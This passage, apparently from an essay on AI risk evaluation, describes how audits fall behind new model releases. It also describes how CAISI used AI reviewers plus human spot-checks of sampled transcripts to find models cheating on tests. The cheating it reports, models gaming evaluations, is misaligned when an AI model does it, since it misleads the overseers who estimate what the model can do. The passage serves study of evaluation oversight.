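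An audit also goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol between METR's first assessment period and its second, which began in August. METR has meanwhile published fewer reports on individual models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine from 2025 and two from 2026, although METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. A small organisation may not be able to do both audits and tests of individual models as fast as new models appear.

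AI reviewers can take over some of the reading. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, found it infeasible for people to check every transcript of its tests for cheating, so it used language models to help with the search. Experts can then read a random sample of the transcripts in which the AI reviewer found nothing. Reading 100 of them at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. If the experts found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such transcripts contain any. That could still leave 30 cases in a set of 1,000, which could change the estimate of what the model can do if they fell on the longest tasks.
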